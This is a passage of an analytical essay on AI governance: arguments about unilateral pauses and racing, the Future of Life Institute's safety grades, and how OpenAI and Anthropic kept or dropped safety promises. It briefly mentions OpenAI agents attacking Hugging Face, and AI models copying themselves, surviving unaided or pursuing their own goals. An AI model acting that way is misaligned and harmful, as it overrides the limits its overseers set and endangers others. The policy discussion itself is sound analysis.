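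But under Irving's pause, the company has to make a similar judgement at the end, when it decides whether others have followed. Rivals might pause some projects, rename others or promise to stop next quarter. They could also wait, knowing that the first company means to resume. His version still has an advantage, because if the company resumes by mistake, the companies are back roughly where they started, while a company that waits for a condition and wrongly judges it unmet never pauses at all.

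The bigger difficulty is getting any company to go first. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, explains that every week of delay gives rivals a chance to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Companies can all agree that a slowdown would make AI safer and still wait for someone else to start. In her example of a company stopping alone, OpenAI halted its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security, after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI was fixing its own problems and did not ask others to join, so the pause wasn't a test of Irving's idea.

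Whether rivals would follow depends on what they want, which the small model leaves out. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that treats the race as a game between a leader and a laggard. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad it would be to lose control of the AI, and how sure they are that there is a prize to win. In some cases both prefer to pause, while in others both race. In a third situation, called Trust, both would rather pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In a fourth, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it.

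Irving's pause makes most sense under Trust, because actually stopping gives rivals better evidence than a promise would. Under Subversion the pause would fail, and the company would have to start again. According to the column, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse, not when its chips are cut off. If that's right, the second half of SURA's slogan, raising awareness, would do more for a global pause than the first half, provided it reaches the laggard too. But this is a result from a simplified game, and it comes from an institute that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

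Lifland proposes something like Irving's pause for the US as a whole. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the US was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the US could without losing. This plan doesn't clearly fit either of Alexander's two classes, because it starts with a unilateral stop, aims at Plan A, and falls back on a slow race that would have to count as Plan C.

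### Would the plan be acceptable if everyone followed it?

Vitalik raised a different objection in late November, with what he called medium confidence. He compared Plan C with a post by an American technology entrepreneur who openly wanted his side to dominate AI. He found Alexander's plan much more thoughtful in tone, but thought that both amounted in practice to arguing that powerful AI is dangerous and that "we are the good guys", so the good guys should build it quickly.

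His argument borrows from a 2010s essay in which Alexander distinguished weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, from weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Vitalik thinks Plan C belongs in the second group, because any company can believe that it is the careful one, widen its lead, and plan to be responsible at the end. He blames a change among AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area, who he says once reasoned on behalf of a large coalition and now reason on behalf of a small one.

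The two plans are similar but not identical. Alexander's first choice is a global pause, and even in his fallback the leading companies would stop and work on safety before releasing anything. But until they stop, rivals see only companies racing as fast as they can. Chinese and American developers can't tell whether the other side intends to pause later. Plan C may therefore make Plan A less likely for a reason unrelated to SURA, because each side can cite the other's speed as a reason not to negotiate.

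Alexander replied with four analogies, which Pace quotes. He thinks both American parties are full of bad people, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and would not ask their candidates to drop out. He hates war but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He wants nuclear disarmament, but not by one country while its enemies keep their weapons. He dislikes Twitter but stays because bad people would dominate it if everyone like him left.

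Pace thought that these comparisons left out the essential point, that what the good side is building is itself the danger. In one of his own comparisons, a group of Mexican citizens prepares to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, promising to restore democracy afterwards. In another, a country stockpiles nuclear weapons so that it can threaten everyone with extinction before a worse country does. In a third, a social media platform is killing its users, and the makers of a rival that works the same way promise to fix theirs once everyone has joined.

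Two of Pace's analogies ask the reader to imagine running a government that has already stopped the worse side and must decide what to do about the other. Alexander could agree that it should stop both, since he wants governments to agree on a pause. Their dispute is about what to do when no government has stopped anyone. Pace's last analogy is closer to that situation. In it, a company that works on safety decides to build a doomsday device too, because its people are more upstanding and slightly more careful than the competition, and an employee must choose whether to stay.

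Who wins matters a great deal in Alexander's examples but hardly at all in Pace's, because there the device will probably kill everyone whoever builds it. Each analogy therefore depends on what its writer already believes about r and Δr, and choosing between them gives nobody a reason to change those beliefs. Pace's argument relies on the word "slightly" where it needs an estimate. If the upstanding company could cut the danger tenfold, an employee would have a strong reason to stay.

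### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Alexander's opponents claim that quitting helps to win a pause by raising awareness. Zvi thinks it "obviously works". Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the most prominent recent test.

It did draw attention. Newsit, a Greek news site, headlined its report with a word that means "uproar". That month, on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said that Coxon's post "broke containment", meaning that it spread far beyond the people who usually follow AI. She said that the musicians Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers were posting about it and that Coxon was spending time with Bernie Sanders. Researchers who publish a worrying result from inside a company seldom reach that kind of audience.

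But he resigned at a very good time to get attention. Sun had been following the change in public mood since about early August, before he left. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and later reports made the incident look much worse. Many Americans were already angry about data centres. The podcast's host pointed out that Soares appeared on Tucker Carlson's show around the same time. Soares is known as the president of MIRI, not for quitting a lab, so people with these views can reach a mass audience without publicly resigning.

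It is also unclear how much the attention raised the chance of a pause. Amodei's first essay on pacing came out in the same weeks, and the New Indian Express reports that Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of it. Coxon has kept campaigning since then and, according to Zvi, has pledged to donate his equity. If there is a pause one day, historians may credit the people who resigned, but nobody can yet estimate how much Coxon changed the odds.

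Suppose, in this model, that a safety researcher would lower r by 0.01 percentage points by staying. If r is 25%, quitting would be better only if it raised the chance of a halt by about 0.045 percentage points. If r is 95%, 0.01 percentage points would be enough. Coxon's resignation may have met either threshold, but most resignations don't attract songwriters and senators. The threshold is lower for someone whose job is to make models more capable, because staying may do nothing for safety.

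A company's staff can also use up this kind of influence. Coxon's warning was news because he had worked at Anthropic, and warnings from the next few people to leave would be news for the same reason. If everyone who shared his views followed SURA's advice at once, the mass resignation would be a much bigger story, but nobody would be left inside to warn the public about what the company did next.

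## Whether grading companies on safety legitimizes what they build

The Future of Life Institute has graded the leading AI companies on safety since December 2024, and it has also called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Abolitionists have reason to be suspicious of these grades. Grading a company on safety seems to imply that it could pass, and the top-ranked company may look too respectable to stop, because it can tell customers and lawmakers that experts found it safer than all its rivals.

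### How FLI grades a company

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, each a specific practice or result, grouped into six domains. Risk assessment, for example, includes whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders check those tests. Current harms covers safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use. Existential safety has four indicators: a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people, its monitoring of the models it uses internally, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers. The other domains are safety frameworks, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

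The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2025) gives five criteria for a good indicator. It should show real differences between companies, measure what they do more than what they promise, rest on enough public evidence, have a clear definition, and reward exceptional practice. An indicator of whether a company trains frontier models at all would fail the first criterion, because every company in the index trains them.

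For the 2026 edition, the staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They cannot verify companies' official reports about themselves and have to assume they are truthful. They also cannot judge how well a company protects its models from theft, because companies rarely publish that information. A company may therefore get a low grade because it behaves badly, or only because it discloses little.

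FLI also emails each company a survey about matters that companies seldom make public, such as their rules for whistleblowers and their financial ties to outside testers. Three of seven companies answered in summer 2025: OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also answered that winter, which made five of eight. In 2026 Meta answered for the first time, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral did not reply, so the total was five of nine. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and so is endorsing FLI's call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

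A panel of outside experts grades the companies. The seven members in 2026 included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford; and David Krueger, who criticised Anthropic's staff to reporters at the time of its listing. Members give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best, and decide how much weight to give each indicator. FLI asks them to grade against a fixed standard, so every company can fail. It averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

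FLI averages letter grades by converting them to points on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3.

### How Anthropic got its C+

Anthropic came top in 2026 with these grades.

| Domain | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | B− | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 |
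| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 |

Anthropic's points add up to 15.3, an average of 2.55 across the six domains, but FLI published a score of 2.66. This is probably because FLI averages the exact domain scores but prints only the letter grades, which it seems to round down. In summer 2025, for example, it printed a 2.5 as a C+, worth 2.3, and a 1.8 as a C−, worth 1.7. Anthropic gets a C+ either way, since a B− starts at 2.7.

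Rounding down can make a tiny change look meaningful. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between winter 2025 and summer 2026, while its score went from 2.31 to 2.28. If all seven reviewers graded OpenAI in a given domain, the whole drop could have come from four of them marking it one step lower there. FLI lists the 2.28 as a C in its table but still calls it a C+ in its text.

The equal weighting matters more to abolitionists. Existential safety counts for a sixth of the overall grade, the same as information sharing. A company with an A in the other five domains and an F in existential safety would average 3.33, a B+, even if it had no serious plan for keeping control of the systems it was trying to build.

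### The grades since 2024

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), and two more in 2025, the second of which was the winter *AI Safety Index* (2025). Each cell below gives a company's overall grade, followed by its grade for existential safety.

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C / D+ | C+ / D | C+ / D | C+ / D+ |
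| OpenAI | D+ / D− | C / F | C+ / D | C / D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ / D | C− / D− | C / D | C / D |
| Meta | F / F | D / F | D / F | D+ / F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D / F | F / F | D / F | D− / F |
| xAI | D− / F | D / F | D / F | F / F |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F / F | D / F | F / F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D− / F | D− / F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F / F |

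Of the 30 grades the companies have received for existential safety, 19 were Fs and none was higher than D+. The three leading companies raised their overall grades between 2024 and 2026, but Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's grades for existential safety were the same in 2026 as in 2024.

Comparisons between editions are rough, because the panel changed and FLI added indicators. Part of Meta's rise and xAI's fall may also reflect how much each company disclosed. xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 in the edition in which it stopped answering the survey. But reviewers had other reasons to mark it down, including reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of children.

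### Other ratings

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. In summer 2025 FLI used SaferAI's assessment for its safety frameworks domain. By 2026 FLI took only indicators and some evidence from SaferAI, and FLI's panel did the scoring. On AI Lab Watch, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman examines in more technical detail what companies do to avert catastrophe. On a companion site, AISafetyClaims.org, he evaluates companies' claims about the safety of their models.

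The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and SaferAI were both still updating their ratings in July 2026, according to FLI, whereas Stein-Perlman had last updated his two sites in September 2025. The Seoul commitment tracker only checks whether companies kept the promises they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, such as publishing a safety framework. One of FLI's indicators now covers those promises, and FLI gives no date for the tracker's last update.

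These ratings are not independent of one another. FLI borrows its framework indicators from SaferAI and some of its evidence on safety research from AI Lab Watch, so agreement between two ratings of a company is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### A ranking by someone who wants a halt

Nate Soares of MIRI ranked the companies more than a year before FLI did. The British government had asked companies to describe their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and Soares reviewed six of the answers. He thought none was close to adequate and would have given every company an F, but he thought some were significantly better than others. He put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, then DeepMind and Microsoft some way behind, with Amazon and Meta last.

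His colleague in the review, Matthew Gray, had read the policies more closely and rated OpenAI about level with Anthropic. He also persuaded Soares to move DeepMind above Microsoft. Gray doubted that anyone could learn much from the documents alone. One company offered up to $15,000 for reports of flaws and another up to $20,000, and it was hard to know whether that mattered. He thought a useful evaluation would have to look at what the companies had done.

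Soares did not think ranking companies committed him to letting them continue. He wrote in the same review that frontier AI could not be scaled responsibly at the time, and that the main target should be an indefinite pause. He welcomed companies naming the conditions under which they would stop, as a first step towards not advancing at all. He also thought testing models might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary.

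He wanted governments to appoint panels of independent actuaries to estimate how much risk each lab imposed on everyone else. The estimates would help determine whether the labs should be allowed to operate. Such estimates would leave much less room for misplaced approval than letter grades do, because a company that might boast of a C+ when its rivals had Ds could hardly boast of a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone, even if its rivals' chance was one in ten.

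Russell, one of FLI's reviewers, also wants numbers. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes him asking for proof that companies can cut the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million. He said that companies instead admit the risk could be one in ten or even one in three. The index doesn't yet contain such estimates. They would be hard to produce and the companies would dispute them, but they would answer the abolitionists' objection better than a stricter letter scale.

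### Does the top grade read as approval?

Some early coverage treated the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) as a contest. The edition's web page lists TIME's headline, "Which AI Companies Are the Safest—and Least Safe?" A blog post at the United Nations University called Anthropic's C the "lone bright spot", though it also described the grade as modest. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, ran a headline about lousy grades instead.

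Later headlines concentrated on failure, and none of the four cited here named a winner. In December 2025, Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) led with the terrible existential-safety grades of Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. The following July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) put the broken promises before the ranking. In South Korea, the headline of 민 (2026), *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*, meant roughly that AI companies were absorbed in development while safety retreated.

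These few articles are not a systematic sample, and many readers see more than the headline. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) said in its summary that Anthropic had scored highest before adding that the industry was failing to combat "existential" threats. Someone choosing a chatbot might remember only that Anthropic scored highest.

Journalists can also use a high grade against the company that earned it. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, opened a newsletter by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts. That is stronger praise than a C+, and it is the misreading that abolitionists fear. But Krishan used the description to make an accusation stronger, because the company was facing questions about a reported link between its technology and a strike on a girls'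 school in Iran that killed around 120 children. Amodei had said he did not know how the military had used the system.

The episode also shows that one conspicuous failing can have little effect on a grade. FLI's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" but still gave it a B− for current harms, the best grade of the nine. They credited it with strong results on safety benchmarks and with refusing some military uses.

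### Can companies advertise their grades?

A company that ranks first has a reason to tell customers. One of FLI's reviewers warned in 2026 of "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the products differ only slightly on the largest risks. On existential safety, the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 was too small to change the letter grade.

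There is little evidence yet that companies use the index this way. Mistral, which ranked last, was the company whose comments reached reporters in July 2026. It told Axios that FLI's approach penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify, because their customers add the safety controls that suit them. AFP's story, published by NDTV as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, reported that Mistral also considered the framework unsuited to how it develops models. Tegmark said that FLI had contacted the company "many, many times" and that it did not answer the survey.

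But companies are more likely to boast to buyers, investors and lawmakers than to reporters writing about the industry's poor grades, so their sales material, stock-market filings and testimony would be better places to look. Some business readers already consult the grades. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), a trade-press article, used the index to raise questions about suppliers' safety controls, and warned that the scores "are not certifications" of how safely individual models work. A buyer who treated them as certifications anyway would probably choose Anthropic.

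Even then, it would be hard to say how much the index had helped Anthropic. Anthropic was promoting itself as the careful company years before FLI first graded it, and critics who accuse it of exploiting that reputation mostly object to the company's own statements. The index might strengthen the reputation by providing outside support for it, or damage it by giving the company a C+.

### What the grades teach people to mean by safety

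A grade can also narrow what people think safety requires. FLI can judge only what companies disclose, so reviewers mostly assess policies, tests and research. A company can improve its grade by producing more of these. In summer 2025, FLI suggested ways companies could raise their grades with "relatively modest effort", such as publishing a whistleblowing policy.

The grades and the reviewers' comments conflict most clearly in the safety frameworks domain. Anthropic removed its conditional pause in February 2026, and a reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade in that domain rose from C+ to B− that year, while its overall score barely moved, from 2.67 to 2.66. Reviewers had reasons to raise the grade, since the new framework was the most detailed of the nine companies' and provided for outside review. The panel had also changed,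 with two reviewers leaving and one joining. Still, anyone who looked only at the grades would have concluded that Anthropic's framework improved in the year it dropped the promise that mattered most to people who want companies to stop.

The index has a similar problem with companies that decide not to build superintelligence. Its four indicators for existential safety concern how well a company prepares to control very powerful AI. A company that renounced superintelligence would have no control strategy to publish and much less to monitor, so it might struggle to get a good grade. In the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute did ask each company either to present a credible plan for controlling superintelligence or to make clear that it did not intend to pursue it. No company in the index has taken the second option, so nobody knows what grade it would bring.

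The reviewers' written comments are much less comforting than the letter grades. One questioned the companies' heavy reliance on inspecting models' inner workings, on the grounds that "detection is not prevention". Another complained that the companies defined dangerous abilities too narrowly and did not explain how they had chosen them. *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024) reports that when the first edition came out, Russell suggested that companies might never be able to guarantee safety with their present methods, in which case the technology was "a dead end". An abolitionist could quote all of this, but the grades spread further than the comments, and a reader who sees only that Anthropic got a C+ will not know that one of the graders doubts the whole approach.

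### The reply from FLI's own campaigns

The behaviour of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a good reason to doubt that grading turns critics into defenders of the companies. FLI published two editions of its safety index in the same year that it called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and it pressed Anthropic to abandon recursive self-improvement four months after giving the company the top grade. Its home page lists the index beside Protect What's Human, its campaign for AI regulation.

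The existential-safety grades help the campaign for a halt. Its supporters can say that experts examined nine companies and that none earned better than a D+ for its preparations to control the AI it hopes to build. A lawmaker would find this more persuasive than a protester's own assessment, because FLI publishes its evidence and gave Anthropic good grades where it thought the company deserved them. The 2026 reviewers also asked companies to promise to pause regardless of what their competitors did, a demand many abolitionists would support as a start.

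The replies depend on the audience believing that the graders are fair. Axios noted that FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that Russell, Krueger and another reviewer, Tegan Maharaj, share serious concerns about advanced AI. Companies with bad grades can use this to dismiss the grades as unfair. FLI also grades companies on whether they endorse its own call for a prohibition, which makes that charge easier to bring, even though this is one of ten indicators in its domain and can have had little effect on any total.

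The panel has not simply rewarded companies that agree with FLI. Z.ai's chief executive signed the call for a prohibition, according to Cumming, and his company received an F for existential safety in the next two editions. In 2026 reviewers described its strategy of deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

Some object that grading uses up critics' time, and it does take a lot of work. For the 2026 index, FLI's staff had to research 333 entries, covering 37 indicators for each of nine companies, and then brief seven reviewers. FLI has more than 35 full-time staff and has kept campaigning, and the grades give it material for its campaigns. The burden would be much heavier for a small group. If a few volunteers could either maintain a rating or organise support for a treaty, someone who expects reform to remove very little risk should want them to work on the treaty.

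### Did companies change after a poor grade?

Grading companies might be justified, even if it gives them some legitimacy, if it made them much safer. FLI's summer 2025 requests allow a rough check of whether it did, because the 2026 edition describes the same practices a year later.

| FLI's request in summer 2025 | Company | Position in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic | Published |
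| Publish the full whistleblowing policy | Google DeepMind, Meta | Some details shared, or related material published |
| Publish the full whistleblowing policy | xAI | Not published |
| Strengthen the draft safety framework | xAI | Final version published, but with no clear authority to enforce it |
| Publish a safety framework | Zhipu AI, DeepSeek | Not published |
| Publish a first concrete plan for controlling very powerful AI | All | Reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the top three |

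Anthropic did what FLI asked on whistleblowing, and the index may have contributed. The company promised to publish its policy after sharing details of it in FLI's winter 2025 survey. But California's law on frontier AI, which protects whistleblowers, took effect in January 2026, so Anthropic had other reasons to write its rules down. FLI itself links the fuller safety frameworks of five companies to approaching legal deadlines in the US and the EU. It is similarly unclear whether the index contributed to Meta's rise from an F to a D+.

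Praise does not seem to keep companies from dropping a good practice either. In summer 2025, FLI commended Anthropic as the only company to run a trial with human participants to test whether its flagship model would help someone create a biological weapon. Anthropic did not run such a trial in its next round of tests, but its risk assessment grade still rose from C+ to B. By 2026, no company had run one for the flagship models that FLI assessed, and Anthropic's grade was back to C+.

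Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and he took their growing participation as a sign that they care. He may be right, since people inside a company can use a bad grade to argue for a budget or a policy. But he is the only source for this claim, and he runs the organisation that publishes the index. So far, companies have most readily made changes that they can put in writing. The request for a plan to control superintelligence, which bears most directly on extinction, has gone unmet in every edition.

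### What would settle it

There is little evidence that grading frontier companies legitimises them or that it makes them safer. An experiment could test the claim about legitimacy fairly cheaply. One group would see FLI's full ranking, with Anthropic at the top. A second would read the same findings about each company without grades or ranking, a third would see only the existential-safety grades, and a control group would read nothing about safety. Researchers would then ask everyone how much they trusted each company and whether they supported a halt.

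If people who saw the full ranking trusted Anthropic more and supported a halt less than people who read the same facts without it, the abolitionists would be right to object to the ranking itself. If both groups supported a halt more than the control group did, grading would be helping the abolitionists' cause, though perhaps less than it could. It would make sense to run the experiment on corporate buyers and legislative staff as well as the public, because their decisions affect the companies more directly.

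Testing whether grades change conduct would take longer. Researchers could compare practices that FLI had told a company to change with similar ones it had not mentioned, excluding any that a new law required. They could also compare graded companies with similar ungraded ones. Mistral offers a limited test, because FLI graded it for the first time in 2026, gave it an F, and asked it to publish a safety framework. But the EU's rules for general-purpose AI already push Mistral towards writing one, so a framework in the next edition would not by itself show that the grade had worked.

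## What reform has won from the companies, and what lasted

Whistleblowing policies are a small part of what critics have asked for. The table below covers the most prominent requests since Google's employees objected to military work in 2018. Companies granted many of them, and have mostly kept their promises to publish documents or drop an embarrassing practice. They have weakened or withdrawn most of the promises that would have slowed them down.

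| What critics asked for | Who asked | What the companies promised | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom for former staff to criticise OpenAI | Departing employees, 2024 | OpenAI would drop its non-disparagement terms | Apparently kept |
| Computing power for alignment research | OpenAI's own alignment researchers, 2023 | A fifth of what OpenAI had then secured, over four years | OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, reportedly without giving it that share |
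| Published safety frameworks | METR, then the British and South Korean governments, 2023–24 | Sixteen companies would each publish one by February 2025 | The leading US companies have one, but Z.ai and Mistral had none in mid-2026 |
| Published whistleblowing policies | Current and former staff, and FLI, 2024–25 | No joint promise | OpenAI and Anthropic have published theirs, and xAI has not |
| No military work | Google's employees, 2018 | Google renounced weapons, and OpenAI's rules for customers barred military use | OpenAI lifted its ban in 2024 and Google in 2025 |
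| Protection against help with biological weapons | METR and its allies, 2023 | Anthropic would add strict safeguards once its models might help novices | In force since May 2025 |
| A pause if safeguards fall short | METR and its allies, 2023 | Anthropic would stop training | Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026 |
| A legal duty to have a safety framework | Reformist campaigners, 2024–25 | Anthropic backed California's bill | In force in California and the EU, and due in New York in January 2027 |

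### OpenAI's promises to its staff

In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and had threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo had refused, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised within days. OpenAI told former staff that they would keep their shares and released most of them from the promise. A year later the Future of Life Institute noted that, of the companies it graded, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so only after press reports about these terms.

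This was an easy request to grant. It concerned one clause, anyone who had signed could see whether OpenAI had dropped it, and dropping it did not delay any models. OpenAI's current employees were also angry because the same threat applied to their own shares, so the company risked losing people it needed, which is more leverage than outside campaigners usually have.

A year earlier, in July 2023, OpenAI had made a promise that would have cost it much more. It set up a "superalignment" team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, and said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, alignment's share of its computing power would have shrunk as it bought more chips. If the total grew tenfold, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of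 it.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. People who knew the team's work told reporters that OpenAI had turned down the team's requests for far less than a fifth. The four years run until July 2027, so the company could still claim that it has not missed the deadline. Outsiders would find that claim hard to check, because OpenAI did not explain how it would measure the fifth.

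### The Seoul commitments and the bans on military work

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

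By the deadline, the largest American signatories had published frameworks, although xAI's was only a draft. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, had frameworks by early 2026, according to GovAI. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute was still asking Zhipu to publish the framework Zhipu had promised in Seoul. A year later, neither Zhipu nor Mistral had published one.

Companies have kept the promise to publish much better than the promise to hold back dangerous models. According to Axios, FLI's reviewers concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". For example, OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company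 can therefore meet the Seoul deadline with a document that no longer contains the most important Seoul promise.

Google's ban on weapons work lasted longer than most. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, the company promised not to build AI for weapons. The promise stayed on its list of principles until February 2025. OpenAI had lifted its general ban on military use a year earlier. Tegmark told Axios that much had changed at companies that once broadly prohibited such work.

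Anthropic is a partial exception. It sells to the US military, but in February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, even though this put a large contract at risk. So a company can keep a limit that could cost it money, at least when it chose the limit itself. That same week, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

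### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) modelled its first Responsible Scaling Policy on the US rules for handling dangerous germs, in which each biosafety level requires stricter precautions than the one below. Of its AI Safety Levels, ASL-1 covered harmless systems such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered models of the time, such as Claude 2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without help. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release whenever its models were about to need stricter precautions than it had in place.

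The policy included a safety margin. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. It designed the tests to give a warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective computing power to become dangerous, so a model that only just avoided a warning would be tested again before it used up the margin. If a test gave a warning and the precautions weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were. If a model had already become dangerous, the company would lock away its parameters and its executives would consider deleting them.

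Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable, because that reasoning would lead to a race to the bottom. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe, but said that even then it would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

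In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government that autumn, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. But its board could change the policy at any time after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the company's directors. Anthropic said it expected most changes to be incremental.

### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

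In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but loosened several related rules. It allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three. Signs that a model could survive by itself would now lead to closer study instead of automatically triggering stricter precautions. Anthropic also widened the emergency exception. According to GovAI, it could now lower its own protections if any other developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, although it would then press the US government to regulate.

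Anthropic admitted to some lapses at the same time, all of which it thought posed minimal risk. Anthropic (2026) says that it finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and did not design its tests in one field to provide the sixfold margin. The missing margin was more serious than the late tests, because without it a fourfold jump could take a model past the danger point before the next test. Still, critics would probably not have learned of these lapses if Anthropic had not published them.

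In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic dropped the requirement that they stop theft by sophisticated insiders. It described the change as minor. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such employees, and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. Zvi complains more generally, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

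The company had also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. By March 2025 it had described abilities that would call for stronger protections, but GovAI says the company never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic (2026) described its higher levels as "largely undefined".

By then the company was also struggling to tell whether its models had crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If the model had been able to, the company would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic admitted that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published the third version of its policy, which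 replaced that threshold with one for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic's main argument was about competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. This is close to the reasoning Anthropic had ruled out in its 2023 footnote.

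When it announced the new version, Anthropic also said that its tests had not given the clear warnings it had hoped to take to governments, and that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It thought no company could meet the strictest requirements alone, and cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy for it to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

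The company still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever others do. If it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, it would also delay a highly capable model until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make that argument and it could not.

Anthropic is unlikely to have to act on either of these promises soon. One applies only if Anthropic is far ahead of its rivals, which it could hardly claim in November 2026, when OpenAI's newest model scored about as well as its own. The other no longer binds Anthropic if even one rival is careless. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, as every company had been before anyone wrote a scaling policy.

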